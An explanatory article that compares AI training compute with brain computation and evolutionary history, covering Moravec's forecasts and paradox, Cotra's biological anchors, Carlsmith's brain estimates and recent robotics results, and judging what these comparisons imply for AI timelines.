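# Training compute and evolutionary time: whether they can be compared, and what the comparison says about AI timelines

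## What is being compared: training compute, brains and evolutionary time

Forecasters compare the training of artificial intelligence (AI) with biological evolution, the only process so far to have produced human intelligence. They measure evolution in years or in computation, and use the result to judge how much work it might take to build a machine of similar ability and when someone might build one.

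In the 1990s and 2000s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when computers would match the human brain in raw speed. Critics replied that speed is useless without the right software, which nobody knew how to write. Machine learning changed the dispute because training uses computation and data to produce software that no one could have written by hand. Forecasters then needed to estimate the cost of training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), circulated a long draft report that asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She based her starting estimates on biology and called them biological anchors. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, one anchor is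 based on the computation of all evolution since the first neurons, another on that of a single person growing up, and the other four on the processing speed of the human brain.

### Counting operations

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a sign, a string of digits, and an exponent that places the decimal point, as in scientific notation. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains the format. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware does it. Both figures are often very large, so writers use a shorthand in which 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

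The Russian-language article *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that in a test, Nvidia trained a model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at a sustained 1.3e19 FLOP/s, or about 1.06e15 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the cluster would perform about 1.1e24 FLOP in a day.

A neural network starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values, and training improves them by trial and error. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a network learning to tell dogs from cats. The network receives a labelled photograph, makes a guess, and adjusts its internal wiring so that a right answer becomes more likely on similar pictures. After a million or more repetitions, it can do the task. The adjustments are usually made by gradient descent, which moves every parameter in the direction that reduces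 the error. A model's training compute is the total arithmetic done during training. It excludes the arithmetic done when the model is used afterwards, which is far smaller for any single use. One image-recognition network of the 2010s needed about 1e19 FLOP to train and about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture.

Outsiders can estimate the total in two main ways. One, common for language models, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six, roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3e23 FLOP. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and by the speed of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million Nvidia H100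 chip-hours, cost about $490 million and used 5e26 FLOP in total, which implies that each chip averaged about 5.6e14 FLOP/s.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3e21 to 5e21 |
| AlphaStar (plays the video game StarCraft II) | 2019 | about 1e23 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 1e27 |

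In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The table's higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), which says that all such numbers are estimates because the companies do not publish the details. The figure is at least plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and 100,000 chips running at the speed of Nvidia's test would perform 1e27 FLOP in about 110 days.

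When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, analysts sometimes estimate its training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and in one case by a factor of more than four. Errors of that size matter a good deal to a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, but very little to a comparison with evolution, where the quantities differ by many orders of magnitude.

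### Giving a brain a speed

Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain needs a justification. The best-known attempt to provide one is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy as groundwork for Cotra's forecast. Carlsmith drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared several methods, of which he most trusts the one that starts from how neurons signal.

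A neuron that receives enough stimulation fires, sending a brief electrical spike down its axon to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. The spike can release chemicals there that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the animal learns. Artificial networks work similarly enough that the brain's computation can be estimated by multiplying the number of synapses, the firing rate and the FLOP needed per spike at each synapse. A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. If reproducing the effect of each one, including learning, takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs the equivalent of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

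Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He is estimating how much compute would be enough, not how fast the brain itself runs, and he leaves open that better software could do the same tasks with less. A single GB300 in Nvidia's test already runs at about 1e15 FLOP/s, but that speed alone does not give it the brain's abilities.

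Much of the dispute over the conversion concerns the last factor in the multiplication, the compute needed to imitate one spike at one synapse. Neurons also influence each other through slowly diffusing chemicals, direct electrical contacts and the electric fields around them, and the brain's other cells, the glia, may take part as well. Carlsmith judges that these mechanisms probably add little. Experts who disagree with him often start from a different default. Some start from a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it leaves out anything important, while others start from the full biophysics of the cell and ask for evidence that any simplification is safe. Most of the experiments that could settle the matter are not possible with present instruments, because nobody can record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

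Two cases show how weak the evidence is. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no one had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. Because they failed on a chip that engineers fully understand, confident estimates of the brain's computing power deserve some suspicion.

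Speed may not be the right thing to measure, because a machine needs memory and fast access to it as much as it needs arithmetic. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store all of its roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are adequate.

### Three biological quantities

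Writers on this subject often conflate three biological measurements. The first is elapsed time, about 600 million years from the first neurons to modern humans. The second is the total computation done by all the nervous systems that existed during those years, which Cotra put at about 1e41 FLOP. The third is the computation done by one human brain as a person grows up. Cotra counts up to age 32, or about 1e9 seconds, which at 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 1e24 FLOP.

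Years do not convert into computation at a fixed rate. A training run on twice as many chips takes half as many days but uses the same total FLOP. Evolution works in parallel on a far greater scale, with vast numbers of animals alive at any moment, so the computation in a million years depends on how many animals there were and how large their nervous systems were. Elapsed time does measure the number of generations, which is how many rounds of selection could follow one another.

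The evolutionary total counts every animal with neurons, including all the lineages that came nowhere near human intelligence. Training compute, by contrast, covers one model's run and omits the failed experiments that came before it. The lifetime figure leaves out even more, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that its genes helped to build, and the figure omits the computation evolution took to produce those genes.

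What the comparison implies depends mostly on which total is used. The two totals are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the largest training runs fall between them. At nearly 1e27 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra's run would be close to a thousand times the lifetime total and about a hundred-trillionth of the evolutionary one. The lifetime total is also uncertain, because Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s puts it anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. GPT-4's run may therefore have used about 2,000 times as much computation as a human upbringing, or only a fifth as much.

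The dates below are approximate, especially the earliest. Soft tissue seldom fossilises, so biologists infer the age of the first neurons from genetic comparisons and from the tracks that early animals left in sediment. They still disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the 600 million years still to run |
|---|---|---|
| First neurons | about 600 million | 100% |
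| First vertebrates | about 520 million | 87% |
| Four-limbed animals on land | about 365 million | 61% |
| First mammals | about 210 million | 35% |
| First primates | about 60 million | 10% |
| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 6 to 7 million | 1% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million | 0.5% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.05% |

Animals could see, move and find food for most of this period. All the differences between people and chimpanzees arose in roughly the last hundredth of it.

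### What the comparison claims

Forecasters and their critics have drawn at least four claims from these quantities:

1. The time evolution took over an ability shows how hard that ability is to build.
2. The total computation of evolution caps what advanced AI can cost.
3. A training run corresponds to one lifetime of learning, and the rest of evolutionary history is the wrong comparison.
4. The growth of the human brain since our ancestors parted from those of the chimpanzee shows how much ability extra computation buys.

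A person can accept some of these claims without the others. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts the evolutionary total as one way to bound the problem but calls it very conservative, because machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. Someone who believes that one lifetime is the right comparison can also agree that evolution's total is an upper limit, but think the true requirement is far lower. Only the claim about difficulty rests on years, and it is ambiguous because "the time evolution took" can mean either the wait before an ability appeared or the time that selection has since had to refine it. Language appeared late, so it seems very hard by the first measure and fairly easy by the second.

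People who say that AI progress "tracks" evolution may also be making stronger or weaker claims. They may mean only that, as training compute grows, models acquire abilities in the same order as animals did. This is easy to check, and a few clear reversals would refute it. A forecaster who measures an ability's difficulty by how long evolution spent refining it expects the reverse order, with the most recently evolved abilities coming first.

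A stronger meaning is that biological computation converts to machine computation at a stable rate. Karnofsky made size comparisons of this kind in 2021, placing large models from before 2020 near the brain of a honeybee and GPT-3 a little below that of a mouse, with the human brain another 100 to 1,000 times larger. If the rate holds, a bee-sized model should be able to do what a bee does. He cites an attempt to check this by Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, which found that the most impressive honeybee abilities appeared to be within reach of AI systems. However, one species cannot show that the rate is constant. That would take agreement at several brain sizes, and a forecaster needs a constant rate to extrapolate from insects and mice to people.

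In its weakest sense, the comparison gives only an upper bound. Evolution shows that some amount of computation was enough, and building the same abilities may take any smaller amount. This bound doesn't predict when abilities will arrive or in what order, and it is very hard to refute. Success with much less computation would be consistent with it. The only direct counterexample would be a search that used as much computation as evolution did and still failed, and no developer can run a search within many orders of magnitude of that size.

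## The view that evolutionary time shows how hard an ability is

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that perceiving and moving must be the hard part of intelligence because they took most of evolutionary history to develop. Reasoning, he argued, must be fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. He therefore wanted researchers to begin with simple robots that sense and act, and he thought such robots could do most things without reasoning in symbols.

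Moravec ranked the abilities the same way in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The observation that computers do well at what people find hard, and badly at what a toddler does without thinking, is now called "Moravec's paradox". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argues that survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that this competition organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract thought, he says, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They fail to notice how well they see because everyone can do it, and they overrate chess because few people play it well.

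Moravec drew his evidence from laboratory work. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

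Brooks counted the time that passed before reasoning appeared, while Moravec counted the time that selection has had to refine each ability. The difference affects whether engineers must build perception and movement before reasoning. They must if reasoning is simple only for a creature that already perceives and moves, but not if it is simple in itself. Moravec's view of difficulty suggests that they could skip perception and movement, but most of his forecasts assumed that they could not.

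### The climb from worm to human

Moravec (2000) also claimed, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, that computers were repeating the growth of nervous systems ten million times faster. He compared the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of common large computers in each decade. Wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons evolved over 570 million years ago, and computers with a few hundred bits of storage appeared around 1940. The first fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. Early amphibians, with a few million neurons, matched the computers of 1965, and early primates, with several billion, matched those of 1995. Computer memory grew about as much each decade as the largest nervous systems had grown every 100 million years.

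The match is loose. Moravec admitted that pairing one neuron with one bit is arbitrary, although a different pairing would leave the slope unchanged. Taken literally, the pairing implied that computers would match the human brain's 100 billion neurons by about 2005, roughly twenty years before the date he got from a more careful estimate.

The careful estimate starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because biologists understand its circuits well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. The calculation has three steps:

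1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges or motion, roughly ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such check. Matching the retina therefore takes 1e6 × 10 × 100 = 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 1e14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

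The third step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, and the answer depends on how one scales up. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by neuron count and got 1e13. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. Even so, 1e14 falls within the range that Carlsmith later reached by a different method.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position. That is equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the result supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction,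 and with a different guess, a machine ten times slower or faster would have fitted the estimate just as well.

He used these figures to rank animals and match each one to a generation of robots. He assumed that hardware determines how fast AI progresses, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticized. He had some reason to assume this. From 1960 to 1990, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and robots barely improved. After 1990, that power doubled every year, and robots began to map offices and drive across country. The decades in the table come from Moravec's 1991 essay, and the speeds come from his 2000 essay.

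| Robot generation | Speed (MIPS) | Expected | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Almost any simple chore, by following a program |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learn on the job from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reason in the abstract about what it sees and does |

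### How the hardware dates fared

Moravec's first dates for human equivalence were far too early. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) put the human brain at about a million times the power of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. In one calculation of this factor, he compared the time a PDP-10 took to filter a picture with the work of the human visual system, which gave 1.6 million. In the other, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, and compared the resulting flow of information with the computer's. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million dollars would buy human equivalence by about 1988.

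A million such computers would carry out about 1e12 instructions per second. In 1991, three years after the deadline, Moravec rated the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer, at 1e9. In his retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that passed 1e13 operations per second and cost about $6 million. That is roughly $600,000 for each 1e12, so the forecast had come true by 2004, up to 16 years late.

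| Forecast made | Speed to match a brain (per second) | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | about 1e12 | $1 million, about 1988 | Up to 16 years late |
| 1988 | 1e13 | $10,000, by 2020 or 2030 | Met |
| 1998 | 1e14 | about $1,000, before 2030 | Close, with the deadline still ahead |

The later forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's estimates for the training of Grok 4 work out at about $2 for an hour on one H100 chip averaging 5.6e14 FLOP/s. At that price, 1e13 FLOP/s costs about $300 for a year without a break, well inside the budget Moravec set in 1988. The 1998 target of 1e14 costs about $3,000 a year, which is far below a human wage but still more than a $1,000 home computer. (Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, but the difference is small beside the tenfold changes in Moravec's own figure.)

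His forecast was good for speed but too optimistic about memory. He estimated that the brain's synapses hold about 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and he expected cheap machines to have that much memory as well as the speed, but no home computer comes near it.

### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec's forecasts of what the machines would do were wrong from the first stage. He expected that by 2010 there would be robots the size of people that could clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook a gourmet meal from fresh ingredients. Shops now sell the small vacuum cleaner he described in 2000, which learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge. But the general-purpose robot still hasn't arrived, and slow hardware is a poor explanation, because one of the chips in Nvidia's 2026 training test runs at about 200,000 times the speed of the "lizard" and ten times that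 of the "human".

Developers built AI that matches humans on some advanced intellectual tasks without first building a system as competent as a lizard or mouse. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, the best models now meet or exceed human performance in competition mathematics and on doctoral-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the success rate of AI agents rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%.

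In 1991 Moravec wrote that the reasoning programs of forty years later should be "quite superhuman". But he thought their symbols would mean nothing until a robot's senses connected them to the world. A medical program, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. This is why he put reasoning about everyday things at the top of his ladder. Language models learned to avoid that kind of mistake from text, without eyes or hands. Brooks's version of the argument has the same problem, because it too treats perception and movement as the foundation that reasoning needs.

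The same events support the claim about difficulty when the abilities compared are furthest apart in age. Machines can do mathematics, which is a recent ability, but mostly can't handle objects, which is an old one. The pattern does not hold across the full order of abilities. The ages below are rough.

| Ability | How long human ancestors have had it | When machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Written arithmetic | a few thousand years | 1940s and 1950s |
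| Formal reasoning | perhaps 100,000 years | simple proofs by 1965, chess in 1997, olympiad mathematics in 2025 |
| Fluent language | under 3 million years | early 2020s |
| Skilled use of the hands | up to 60 million years | not yet reliable |
| Running on land | up to 365 million years | 2026, on a track |
| Recognising objects by sight | over 500 million years | 2010s |

If an ability's difficulty depended only on its age, the dates would get later from top to bottom. Sight breaks the order, since machines learned to recognise objects some years before they could hold a conversation. Running breaks it too. Fung (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Running on a flat track to a fixed finish line is much easier than running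 across a forest floor. Still, machines have acquired the physical skills in roughly the order they evolved, with sight first, then running, then hands.

Moravec's 1998 essay forecast the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured the abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as the high peaks. Computers have matched people in the lowlands and foothills, as he expected. But a chatbot can now converse on almost any subject, which covers a good part of social interaction, and the sprinting robot has made a start on locomotion. Hand-eye coordination is the only one of the three peaks that is still mostly beyond machines.

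So the age of an ability separates physical skills from symbolic ones, but does little to predict the order within either group. That is about one successful comparison, which is weak evidence for a general law.

### Robots in 2026

The evidence on robots' hands is mixed, and much of it comes from companies with robots to sell. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, a research outline from the University of Pennsylvania, Posa (2025) writes that robots are less dexterous than a toddler and that the gap between abstract AI and physical skill is widening. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* states that the best robot hands now match or surpass human ones. Both claims can be true if Posa is describing what robots can do with their hands and the newspaper is describing the hands themselves. The newspaper also reports that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times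 a day for years.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is the source of a widely repeated figure that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 realistic household activities, where the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. The figure is therefore the best entrant's score on one demanding test, not a survey of robots working in people's homes.

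Other results from the past year are better. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 "Humanoid Olympic" challenges, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15. The company reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. It also tried a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data, which succeeded at none of the tasks.

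Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He is still cautious because the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

The newest result relevant to that worry is from September 2026, when the robot maker Figure tested its robots in 30 homes where they had never trained. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This is also a company's claim about its own product. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives good reasons to discount demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts or a scene arranged to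 suit the robot.

Factories contain about five million industrial robots, but they are weak evidence here because most follow scripts or a human operator. Epoch AI excludes such machines from its assessment of autonomous robots for the same reason.

### A modern defence

The most careful recent version of the argument, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), drops the idea that age alone makes an ability hard. The ability must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, as seeing and moving have. Erdil adds this second condition to explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do, even though animals have communicated for a very long time. Communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species does it badly, so there was little selection for it until human culture took off.

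Erdil proposes using the variation in a trait as a proxy for past selection, which nobody can measure directly. Strong, prolonged selection on a trait leaves little variation in it. Healthy people differ little in how efficiently their bodies use energy, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. A large gap between typical and top performers with equal training therefore suggests that there has been little selection for the ability, and that machines should acquire it early. This also explains the sense of paradox, because people judge how hard a task is by how much the best performers outperform the rest.

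In December 2024 he listed the work he expected machines to take over first: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and composing, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to follow later. Nearly two years on, the gains in mathematics and software fit his list, as does the lack of robots that can replace plumbers. This was not a hard test, because chatbots were already writing code when he made the list, and a forecaster who knew nothing about evolution could have got much of it right by extending the trend.

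Erdil also concedes a gap in the theory, since extra time helps selection only if there is a better design to find. If evolution had reached the best possible eye early on, the hundreds of millions of years since then would not have made it any harder to copy. He takes AI's poor performance on such tasks as a sign that evolution kept improving the abilities they require. This is reasonable but somewhat circular, because the theory is meant to explain that poor performance.

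### Whether the examples are selected

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are easy either only for people or only for machines. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, or too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those left out, the remaining examples are bound to show people and machines having opposite strengths. Another essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reaches the milder conclusion that how hard a task is for people is not well aligned with how hard it is for machines.

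This is a strong objection to the popular slogan. It is weaker against the claim about evolution, which ranks abilities by their age and covers only things that people or animals can actually do. Nobody can reliably predict stock prices, so the claim doesn't cover that task. Noughts and crosses is a recent invention and easy to program, as the claim predicts. Judging how bright a scene is counts against the claim, because animals sensed light before they had eyes and machines can do it easily. A fair test would need more than the table's six rows. It would list many abilities, date each one and compare the dates with the history of AI.

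*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also points out that people cited computer vision as proof of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. If supporters drop each example once machines succeed at it, the paradox means only that unsolved problems are unsolved, and no evidence could refute it. Moravec and Erdil are less open to this complaint than most, because they named in advance the skills that should come late. If dependable robot plumbers arrived before dependable AI software engineers, that would be clear evidence against Erdil's view.

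The essay is less convincing on reasoning. It claims that machines reason well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. But programming is much more open than chess, and agents have improved at it very fast. The essay's fallback claim, that machines improve where a computer can check the answer, fits programming well.

Physical Intelligence offers another explanation for the gap: robots lag because they lack data. People have written down a vast amount of mathematics and computer code, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Figure's trials lend this explanation some support. Its model finished 56% of the household trials when trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour, but only 9% when trained without it under otherwise the same conditions.

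A shortage of data and a long evolutionary history may both help explain why a skill is hard for robots. People never had to write down the skills that selection built into the body long ago. A child who inherits a brain ready to learn grasping needs few examples, while a robot has to learn from recordings what the child inherits. If so, the number of years of evolution matters less than how hard it is to collect those recordings. Holson's impression is that each step towards coping with new surroundings takes about ten times as much data as the last, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

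## The view that evolution's total computation caps the cost of advanced AI

Evolution's total computation can also serve as an upper limit on the computation needed to build advanced AI. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human beings with a finite amount of computation. Engineers with the same amount should be able to produce something just as intelligent, if only by copying the method.

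The philosopher David Chalmers argued from two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the second premise can rest on two different ideas. The first is a general optimism that engineers will solve any problem that blind selection solved, because such a problem can't be extremely hard. Evidence for that optimism has to come from outside evolution. The second is that genetic algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate programs much as nature does with organisms, should match evolution's results on fast enough computers. Only this second version uses an estimate of evolution's computation to set an upper limit on the computation AI would need. Both versions assume that evolution did not get extraordinarily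 lucky on Earth. We can't take that for granted, because we would not exist to ask the question if evolution had failed to produce intelligence here.

### An estimate from insect neurons

Much of what evolution did is irrelevant to an engineer building AI. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although those may have taken up a large share of all selection. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only nervous systems. They count neurons instead of animals because testing each candidate usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing intelligence probably means simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

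There are about 1e19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 1e5, there would be 1e24 insect neurons. This estimate is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals gives a total of 1e25. Humans add little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than 1e7 of them, with fewer than 1e18 neurons altogether.

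The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models need another three or four orders of magnitude, and models that treat groups of neurons as units need two or three fewer. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

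Those figures are rates, so they can't be compared directly with a total such as Cotra's 1e41 FLOP. Over a year of about 3e7 seconds, they give totals of roughly 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The lower rate also seems to contain an error. At the lowest setting, each neuron needs 1 FLOP/s, so simulating 1e25 neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 1e34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed figure. With that correction, the lowest total is about 3e41 FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate eight years later, which was based on different animals.

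In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would not close the gap, and that bigger machines or longer runs would contribute only a few orders of magnitude. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude, just about enough to reach their printed minimum of 1e31 FLOP/s. Reaching the corrected minimum would take about 120 years, and reaching the maximum nearly 190, so the correction strengthens their conclusion.

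They also thought that engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste, but they couldn't estimate how much computation this would save. It might reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. In 2012, then, the upper limit was far more computation than anyone could run, and nobody knew how much less would be enough.

### From worms to 1e41

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on at any moment. (TAI is transformative AI.) The calculation runs as follows:

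1. The 600 million years since the first neurons are roughly 1e16 seconds.
2. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. She takes 1e21.
3. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 1e4 FLOP/s.
4. Together the worms perform 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP/s.
5. Over the whole period this comes to 1e16 × 1e25 = 1e41 FLOP.

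She treats the typical creature of the past 600 million years as a worm because the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. People now perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes (seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform about 7e24 FLOP/s), but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of that time. She admits that she did not investigate these inputs thoroughly.

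The total is the product of three inputs, so changing any one of them by a factor of ten changes the total by a factor of ten. The table varies one input at a time and then all three together.

| Input changed | Value used | Alternative | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1e16 seconds | 2e16 (600 million years without the rounding) | 2e41 |
| Time | 1e16 seconds | 2e15 (only the 60 million years since the first primates) | 2e40 |
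| Animals alive at once | 1e21 | 1e20 to 1e22 | 1e40 to 1e42 |
| Speed of each animal | 1e4 FLOP/s | 1e3 to 1e6 FLOP/s | 1e40 to 1e43 |
| All three | as above | all lowest to all highest | 2e38 to 2e44 |

The range for an animal's computing speed comes from applying Carlsmith's uncertainty about the human brain to the worm. His figures imply 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse, or roughly 1e3 to 1e6 FLOP/s for the worm's 7,500 synapses.

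The time span matters little, since excluding the first nine-tenths of the history of neurons lowers the total only tenfold. The choice of animals can matter more. Shulman and Bostrom's 1e24 insect neurons, at 1,000 FLOP/s each, would perform 1e27 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as all the worms, and would raise the total to 1e43. If each insect had only a few thousand neurons, insects would perform only a few times as much as the worms.

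A much narrower count covers only *Homo sapiens*. Ten million people at 1e15 FLOP/s each, over the species' 300,000 years, come to about 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure. That total can't be a ceiling, because human intelligence had almost fully evolved before the count begins.

### A best guess and a ceiling

To turn 1e41 into a probability distribution, Cotra starts with a distribution that reflects her uncertainty about each input and about whether machine-learning architectures are more or less efficient than brains. She then multiplies it by a second distribution, which spans about five orders of magnitude, is centred on a factor of one and is skewed towards smaller values. The result has a median near 1e41 and a long tail of smaller values. If evolution is the right guide, her central estimate is that advanced AI would need about as much computation as evolution used, and she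 thinks there is a substantial chance that far less would be enough.

She rules out training requirements below about 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduces the probability of requirements up to 1e27 FLOP, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute. These adjustments remove less than 5% of the evolution anchor's distribution.

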